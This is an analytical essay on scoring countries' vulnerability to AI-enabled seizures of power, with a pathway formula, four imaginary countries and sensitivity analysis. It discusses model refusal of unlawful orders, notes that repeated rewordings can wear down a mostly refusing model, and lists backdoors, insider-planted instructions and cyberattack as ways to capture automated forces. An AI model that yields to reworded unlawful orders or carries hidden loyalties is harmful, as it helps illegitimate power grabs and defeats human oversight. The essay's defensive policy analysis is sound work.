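Even if a supplier can't withdraw its model, the model might still refuse a request, and some developers have written such refusals into their rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, and requires it to refuse such requests even from Anthropic. Consistent with the theory of coups described earlier, the company wants Claude's refusal to replace some of the protection lost when machines take over the work of soldiers and officials. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or persecution, or to erode participation in civic processes.

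These documents show what the developers intend. Anthropic also states that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so it is unclear how a model built for an army would behave.

The orders in Seoul included approving a flight, blocking a gate and seizing an election commission's servers. A president using AI would probably give it tasks like these one at a time, with an official reason for each. A convincing test of refusal would therefore use such sequences rather than ask a chatbot to plan a coup. Testers would have to run them many times, with lawful orders mixed in, and report how often the model refused unlawful orders and how often it wrongly refused lawful ones. The second rate matters because an army won't keep a model that blocks half its legitimate work.

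High refusal rates could also be misleading. If a model refuses an unlawful order 95% of the time and each rewording counts as an independent attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 64%. A colonel given the same order 20 times would remember the earlier attempts and could call a judge. Copies of one model also tend to fail together, so a wording that works on one machine may work on every machine at once. But a model that reliably refused would be far harder to bribe or frighten than a colonel, and if its reliability could be demonstrated, it would be a real command-chain control.

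The dispute with the Pentagon gives developers who want defence contracts a reason to build fewer restrictions into military models. The appeals court cited the restrictions that Anthropic encodes in Claude as support for the designation. Governments may accept models that refuse to break the law if the company and the government agree about what the law is, but Forethought's scenarios depend on cases where they disagree.

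### Who may use the most capable models

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic first gave access to its own staff and a few customers, then to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before other developers caught up.

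Supporters of Anthropic's restriction say it gives defenders a head start. Critics accept that but worry that a private company decided which organisations deserved protection and which could be trusted with a powerful weapon, with no criteria set by a public body. Both have a point, and the value of the restriction depends on how long it lasts. If rivals release similar models within months, defenders will lose their head start at about the same time as Anthropic loses its exclusive access.

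The critics also claim that a plotter with Mythos would need fewer accomplices. This seems right for sabotage, since a small group with such a model could attack a power grid or a telephone network without recruiting a large team of skilled hackers. The claim is less convincing for seizing a state, because no model can hack an army's autonomous weapons before the army has deployed them.

Sabotage could still help a plotter keep the remaining human units from intervening. In the hypothetical attack tree for Country A, the need to do this was the strongest barrier on the machines' pathway, with a value of 0.4. If a cyberattack cut the units' communications at the right moment and lowered that barrier to 0.2, the country's protection would fall by half. Officers who heard nothing might also assume that everyone else had already given in.

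Mythos also shows a problem with scoring dispersion. Restricting such a model concentrates control of AI and lowers the protection score, while releasing it to everyone raises the score but also gives the tool to every would-be plotter. Spreading authority over weapons is protective because each additional person can refuse, but each additional user of a tool that one person can use alone is another possible attacker.

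### Institutions can weaken quickly

Because armed forces still rely mostly on human soldiers, strong institutions ought to matter a good deal today. But institutional scores have fallen sharply in the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies. V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025, its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. Hungary under Viktor Orbán took more than four years to decline as far, and India and Turkey took about a decade.

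V-Dem's score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. The score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, and the California ruling for Anthropic is an example of a court still deciding against the executive. The scores rest on expert judgments, and some of the drop reflects the president's party controlling Congress, which an election can change. V-Dem also reassesses elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 score still used the free and fair vote of 2024.

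If the legislative score is the whole institutional component and dispersion of AI control stays at 0.1, the fall lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.48 to about 0.36 and the geometric mean from 0.29 to 0.25, but leaves the minimum at 0.10. An average therefore makes the country's rating depend heavily on a score that fell by nearly a third in a year. Using the minimum would leave the fall out of the rating entirely, which would be a serious mistake while the army is mostly human and a determined legislature could still stop a seizure of power.

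The losses have also weakened Congress, the institution most needed to oversee automated force. Congress would have to question the new command's powers, confirm its commander and write any limits on domestic use into law. The Pentagon plans to have the command running by October 2027, and a rating based on how Congress behaved in 2024 would greatly overstate the scrutiny the command is likely to get.

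## Building a score that limits compensation

An average gives Congress the same credit whether the army consists of soldiers or machines, and the minimum may give it no credit in either case. For institutions to count only where they can stop a power seizure, the formula has to include the pathways to one. That means listing the pathways and their steps, placing every institution at the step it blocks, choosing rules to combine the results, and testing the resulting scores. The example below does this for four imaginary countries with invented numbers, so it can show what a set of assumptions implies but not whether they are true.

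### Placing the institutions

Whoever builds the score can reduce Forethought's pathways to two by asking whose obedience a person seizing power needs. That person can rely on soldiers, police and officials, as in a conventional coup, or on automated force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to capture an automated military, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattack.

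Any such list is incomplete. Forethought considered three more routes and set them aside: a company that outgrows the state, AI so persuasive that people hand over the government, and someone who releases a power-seeking AI system that later hands him the power. The company might need only to make legal purchases, so its route may not count as a power seizure.

To place an institution, the builder can ask whether it would still stop someone whose machines obey him and who ignores everybody else.

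| Institution or control | How it blocks a seizure | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who refuse unlawful orders | The seizer runs short of troops | Institutions |
| A court ruling or a vote in parliament | Soldiers and police act on it | Institutions |
| A free press | People learn of the plot in time to resist | Institutions |
| A law requiring two signatures for armed machines | Officials obey the law | Institutions |
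| A lock that needs both signatures | The machines don't move | Command-chain controls |
| A court that holds one of the two keys | The machines don't move | Command-chain controls |
| An audit that can block deployment | Disloyal machines never reach the army | Command-chain controls |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) supports keeping refusal on the people's pathway. It predicts that automation will weaken refusal of particular orders, as well as the threat that security forces will overthrow a government or let others do so.

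The same institution can appear in both components. A parliament's vote to end martial law depends on people obeying it, while its power to withhold a launch code can stop the machines themselves, so whoever builds the score has to rate the two powers separately. If one general rating of "parliamentary strength" went into both components, strong institutions would offset AI centralization, and few readers would notice.

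Each component also needs its own rule for combining its parts. An attacker can choose among methods such as hacking, backdoors and political pressure, and will use the one the country is least protected against. A country that scores 0.9 against three methods and 0.1 against hacking averages 0.7, but its command-chain controls should score 0.1. Institutions on the people's pathway can partly substitute for one another, so averaging their scores is defensible.

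### The formula

Let *I* be institutional constraints, *C* AI centralization and *K* command-chain controls, each from 0 to 1. Here *C* is the largest share of a country's automated force that one person or small group could direct. A high *C* is dangerous, while a high *I* or *K* is protective. The calculation has four lines:

V₁ = 1 − I

g(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(C − 0.6)))

V₂ = g(C) × (1 − K)

V = 1 − (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)

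V₁ is the chance that an attempt through people succeeds. V₂ is the chance that an attempt through machines succeeds. That attempt succeeds only if the seizer commands enough machines and the controls fail to stop him. V is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds if he tries both and the outcomes are independent.

The function g is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. It is 0.002 when *C* is 0.3, 0.12 at 0.5, exactly 0.5 at the critical level of 0.6, 0.88 at 0.7 and almost 1 at 0.9. The number 20 sets how steeply it climbs. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* lists logistic curves among the common ways to build a threshold into an index, and says the choice of curve needs an empirical or normative justification. This curve has neither, because the critical level of 0.6 and the steepness of 20 are both invented.

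V is conditional on an attempt, so it doesn't measure how often anyone tries. A country where nobody would attempt a coup could still have a high V.

Treating *I* as a probability also requires more than ordinary scores provide. An *I* of 0.9 means that nine out of ten attempts through people would fail, whereas V-Dem's score of 0.84 for judicial constraints in the United States is not a failure rate. The Cline Center's data allow a rough check. Excluding conspiracies, about 54% of the coup attempts in the data succeeded, so the typical country that suffers an attempt would have an *I* of about 0.46. Plotters presumably prefer countries where they expect to win, so the figure is weak evidence about countries that have had no attempts. There is no such check for V₂.

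The formula also assumes that each country has automated so much of its force that the remaining human units couldn't defeat the machines. No country is known to have done this, and the assumption matters more than any other.

### Four countries

| Country | I | C | K | V₁ | V₂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| South | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
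| East | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| West | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

North resembles Country A, the old democracy where a handful of people control the AI, and has almost no locks on its machines. An attempt through people has a 10% chance of succeeding there and an attempt through machines has a 90% chance, so the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. South is the same country with good locks.

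The usual rules give different results. The next table applies them to *I*, 1 − *C* and *K* with equal weights, then converts protection to vulnerability.

| Rule | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway formula | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

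The arithmetic mean gives North and East the same score and rates West as slightly more vulnerable than South. The geometric mean separates North from East but still rates West as more vulnerable than South, and the minimum gives all four countries the same score. Each of these rules penalizes West for having no locks, although nobody in West controls enough machines for the locks to matter. Choosing a stricter average limits compensation but doesn't fix that mistake.

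If North made its institutions perfect, its vulnerability would fall from 0.91 to 0.90. If it raised its command-chain controls to South's level, its vulnerability would fall to 0.28. In West, perfect institutions would remove nearly all of the remaining vulnerability, while better command-chain controls would have no visible effect. So in this model, command-chain controls offset AI centralization and institutions don't. This result follows from the builder's choice to put *K* into V₂ and leave *I* out. Including *I* as well would have made institutions appear to offset AI centralization too.

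Protection, 1 − V, equals *I* × (1 − V₂), so it can never exceed 1 − V₂, however good a country's institutions are. In North, that limit is 0.10. Protection can't exceed *I* either, so a country with institutions at 0.2 has a vulnerability of at least 0.8, even if nobody there controls any armed machines. Dispersed AI doesn't make up for weak institutions, which seems right as long as ordinary soldiers can still stage a coup.

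West's low vulnerability score is the most sensitive to mistakes in the assessment. If its separate commands share a secret loyalty, the true *C* may be 0.9, which would make West as vulnerable as North despite its different organization chart. An overlooked pathway would also affect West most. A third route with a 30% chance of success would raise its vulnerability from 0.10 to 0.37, but North's only from 0.91 to 0.94.

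### When human units could still win

The builder can relax the assumption about human units by adding one number. Let *h* be the chance that the remaining human units could defeat the machines. If they could, institutions would protect the country on the machines' pathway as well. If they couldn't, institutions would drop out, as before. This gives

V₂ = g(C) × (1 − K) × (1 − hI)

| Chance that human units could win (h) | North | South | East | West |
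|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

North is far safer than East when human units would certainly win and far more exposed when they would certainly lose. The two countries change places when the chance is about even, though neither has changed its institutions, its command structure or its locks. (When *h* is 1, North's true figure may be nearer 0.10 than 0.18, because the same officers would probably decide both attempts.)

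Most of the disagreement about compensation is therefore about *h*. People who trust North's courts can accept the whole formula and believe that its army could still beat the machines. That belief can be tested against evidence such as military exercises, weapons inventories, and figures on how many people a unit needs to operate. There is no comparable evidence to settle whether courts are "more important" than control of AI.

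Civilian refusal could have its own factor. If a strike like the one that defeated Kapp had a 30% chance of defeating a seizure by machines, North's vulnerability with *h* at 0 would be 0.67 instead of 0.91. The score's builder would have to decide whether AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

### Moving the critical level

The curve g can also be read as uncertainty about where the threshold lies. A steepness of 20 around 0.6 means being 80% sure that the critical level is between 0.49 and 0.71, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence. With a steepness of 5, the 80% range runs from 0.16 to slightly above 1, which is close to not knowing where the threshold is.

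| Critical level | Steepness | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

A critical level of 0.2 is plausible, given Forethought's examples of coups by a few dozen soldiers while everybody else stood aside. At that level, South replaces West as the safest of the four, and East becomes more vulnerable than North.

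South's score hardly changes, because its command-chain controls keep V₂ at or below 0.2 wherever the threshold lies. This is a good argument for installing such controls early, since dispersing command protects a country only if it goes far enough, and nobody knows how far that is.

The argument depends on *K* being accurate. A safeguard that requires a second person's approval should add nothing to *K* if the person seizing power appointed the approver, as with Seoul's airspace rule.

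### Dropping independence

The last line of the formula treats success through people and success through machines as independent events. V can be as low as the larger of V₁ and V₂ if the two tend to succeed together, and as high as their sum if they never coincide. North's score is then between 0.90 and 1.00, East's between 0.50 and 0.61, and South's between 0.20 and 0.30, while West's stays at 0.10. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranking doesn't change. The lower ends also apply to a seizer who can try only one pathway and picks the easier one, as in the attack tree for Country A.

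It matters more if one component changes another. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that an AI-enhanced security apparatus might predict unrest and shut it down early, which would weaken the people on whom *I* depends. Good locks on weapons would not prevent this kind of surveillance. Suppose concentrated control of machines halves *I* once *C* is well past the critical level, and reduces it by less below that. South's vulnerability then rises from 0.28 to 0.64 and overtakes East's, which rises only to 0.58.

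AI could also strengthen institutions. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on smaller wars and fragile states, AI's effect on a bureaucracy depends on whether it mainly augments human oversight or replaces it. The paper treats the possibility of stronger institutions as the more speculative one. Someone building the score therefore can't be certain whether this correction should be positive or negative, or how large it should be.

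Institutions also maintain the locks. If South's institutions fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and its locks stayed at 0.8, its vulnerability would rise to 0.60. If the weaker legislature also let the locks decay to 0.4, vulnerability would rise to 0.80. A score that forecasts several years ahead should therefore let *K* depend on *I*.

Forethought's view that its risk factors reinforce one another implies higher vulnerability than the simple formula gives, as do most of these corrections. But that view doesn't include numbers for the corrections, and adding them all at once would produce a formula that nobody could check.

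### Vetoes and caps

Builders who find this too elaborate can keep an ordinary average and add one rule about AI centralization. A simple veto would fail every country with a *C* above 0.6, including both North and South, and so would ignore the difference that strong institutions make. A better version would fail a country only if its *C* is above 0.6 and its *K* is below 0.5.

A cap is milder. It limits how good such a country's overall grade can be and otherwise leaves the average unchanged. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* mentions a harsh form, in which a country that misses an environmental threshold automatically gets the minimum score.

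Caps are most useful in an index with many institutional indicators. Suppose the builder enters North's courts, legislature, elections, press and armed forces separately, each at 0.9, and adds dispersion of AI control and command-chain controls at 0.1 each. The average protection is 0.67 despite the two low scores. Capping protection at 0.30 raises North's vulnerability to 0.70, and adding more institutional indicators cannot lower it. The cap has to apply to the final grade. If the builder caps only the group of AI components and then averages it with the institutions, the institutions still offset the AI score.

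A country with the same machines as North and institutions at 0.2 averages 0.17, which is below the cap, so it keeps that score. Under a veto, both it and North would fail. A country with the same machines and institutions at 0.6 averages 0.46, but the cap reduces its score to 0.30, the same as North's. Its legislature could improve the courts for a decade without raising that score.

Fixed cut-offs also let small changes cause large jumps in the score. If North raised its command-chain controls to 0.49, the cap would still hold its protection at 0.30. At 0.51 the cap would no longer apply and protection would rise to 0.73, even though the government had added only a trivial safeguard. Under the pathway formula, the same step would lower vulnerability from 0.56 to 0.54. The steep part of the logistic curve creates a milder version of the same problem. In a country with North's institutions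 and locks, a rise in *C* from 0.58 to 0.62 increases vulnerability by 0.16.

A sliding cap avoids most of this. The builder takes the seven-component average but caps protection at 1 − V₂. Vulnerability is then 0.90 for North, 0.23 for South, 0.56 for East and 0.24 for West. These figures are close to the pathway formula's except in West, where the average still deducts for locks the country doesn't need. An organisation that already publishes an average could adopt this rule without rebuilding its index and explain it in a sentence.

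### What strictness costs

Rules that focus on the lowest component score tend to understate a country's protection, because the lowest score is often the one with the largest downward error. Suppose two components have the same true protection score and the builder measures each with an independent, normally distributed error. The lower measurement is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true score. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a country whose true score is 0.50 gets about 0.44 on average. With five equal components, the shortfall is 1.16 standard deviations and the country gets about 0.38.

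This bias nearly disappears once the true scores are two standard deviations apart. Country A, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, would lose nothing, while Country B, with 0.5 on both, would lose 0.06. Using the minimum to expose lopsided countries therefore also lowers the scores of balanced ones.

The European Union has long used a weakest-link rule in water policy. Its guidance recommends giving a lake the status of its worst biological element, a rule called "one-out, all-out". Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015) tested the rule in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, using ten Polish lakes and five elements, from plankton to fish. They simulated each measurement 10,000 times with random error and counted how often a lake changed class.

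As the errors grew, the weakest-link rule misclassified more lakes, mostly by rating them too low, while averaging the classes did not become significantly less accurate. But averaging rated more lakes too high, and the total number of mistakes didn't differ significantly between the rules. Moe and colleagues treated the class from the original measurements as correct, so their results show how each rule responds to noise, not which rule classifies lakes more accurately. The choice between the rules depends partly on which mistake is worse. Underrating a lake wastes money on restoration, while overrating it leaves the damage in place. Someone who thinks a missed power seizure is much worse than a false alarm can reasonably accept the weakest-link rule's bias, but should say so.

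The EU guidance also allows assessors to leave out an element they measure badly. Moe and colleagues warn that the omitted element may be the most vulnerable one, and that an element assessors routinely ignore may eventually drop out of monitoring. In an AI index, the badly measured components would be centralization and command-chain controls. Without them, the index would be very reliable but would not measure what it was meant to measure.

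*Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) found the weakest-link rule acceptable when the elements responded to different pressures and the measurements weren't too uncertain. Adding elements changed the results, which was a particular problem when all of them measured the same pressure. A vulnerability score would have the same problem if it took the lowest of five noisy estimates of who commands the drones. Averaging the five before applying the rule would be better.

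The most damaging mistake is to make the wrong factor decisive. Suppose a builder sets *h* to 0 and publishes 0.91 for North, when its human units would certainly win. North's true vulnerability is at most about 0.18. Alarmed by the score, its government spends everything on locks and raises *K* from 0.1 to 0.8, which lowers the true figure to 0.12. Improving its institutions from 0.9 to 0.95 would have lowered it to 0.09, but the published index would have shown almost no benefit. An average would also have been inaccurate for North, but it would have shown some benefit from either reform.

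### What to publish

A builder should not publish any single number from this model on its own. Each country's component profile should come first, because a legislator can see where North's problem is from 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 but not from a vulnerability of 0.91. Next to the profile, the builder should show the results under several rules, including at least an average, the pathway formula, and the pathway formula with *h* set to 1. If a country scores badly under all of them, as East does, its government has no reason to delay action over the dispute about compensation. North's rating depends on how that dispute is resolved, and readers should be able to see that.

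*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, reports its results under changed weights and under a geometric mean. It cites Saltelli's warning that, without serious sensitivity analysis, builders can construct an index "to tell any story". In one check, an extreme change of weights left the ranking very similar, with a correlation of 0.957, but moved ten jurisdictions to a different tier. If a ministry bases its decisions on tiers, a builder has to list the countries that move, because the correlation does not show which ones did.

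Each score also needs a range, and the source of the range makes a large difference.

| Range of vulnerability from | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of up to 0.1 in every component | 0.79–1.00 | 0.10–0.44 | 0.41–0.80 | 0.00–0.21 |
| The five threshold settings above | 0.76–0.91 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.50–0.95 | 0.10–0.81 |
| The average to the worst component | 0.63–0.90 | 0.40–0.90 | 0.63–0.90 | 0.43–0.90 |

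The top row assumes that all three errors point the same way, which is pessimistic. A Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score thousands of times with random values for each component, would give narrower and more realistic ranges. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers container shipping in 185 economies, recommends such simulations as a comprehensive way to carry uncertainty through to the final score. But they capture only the uncertainty that the builder includes. For example, if every run used a critical level of 0.6, West would look safe in nearly all of them.

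The bottom row shows the interval that Mazziotta and Pareto propose, reversed to measure vulnerability. They point out that its width measures how unbalanced a country's components are, and that it isn't a confidence interval. All four pathway scores fall outside it, though North's is only just outside. The interval covers disagreement about how far components compensate for one another, but it assumes that every component matters in every country. The pathway formula doesn't make that assumption. Publishing only this interval would wrongly suggest that it covers every reasonable view.

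The builder should also fix the critical level, the steepness and *h* before scoring any real country, and publish the reasons. Nardo and colleagues warn that builders can use such subjective choices to manipulate an index, and in this index changing the critical level alone can move a country's score from 0.10 to 0.81. In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell and colleagues described their CORDA index as an early pilot and encouraged readers to challenge it. An index that uses an invented threshold should be labelled at least as plainly, on the same page as the ranking.
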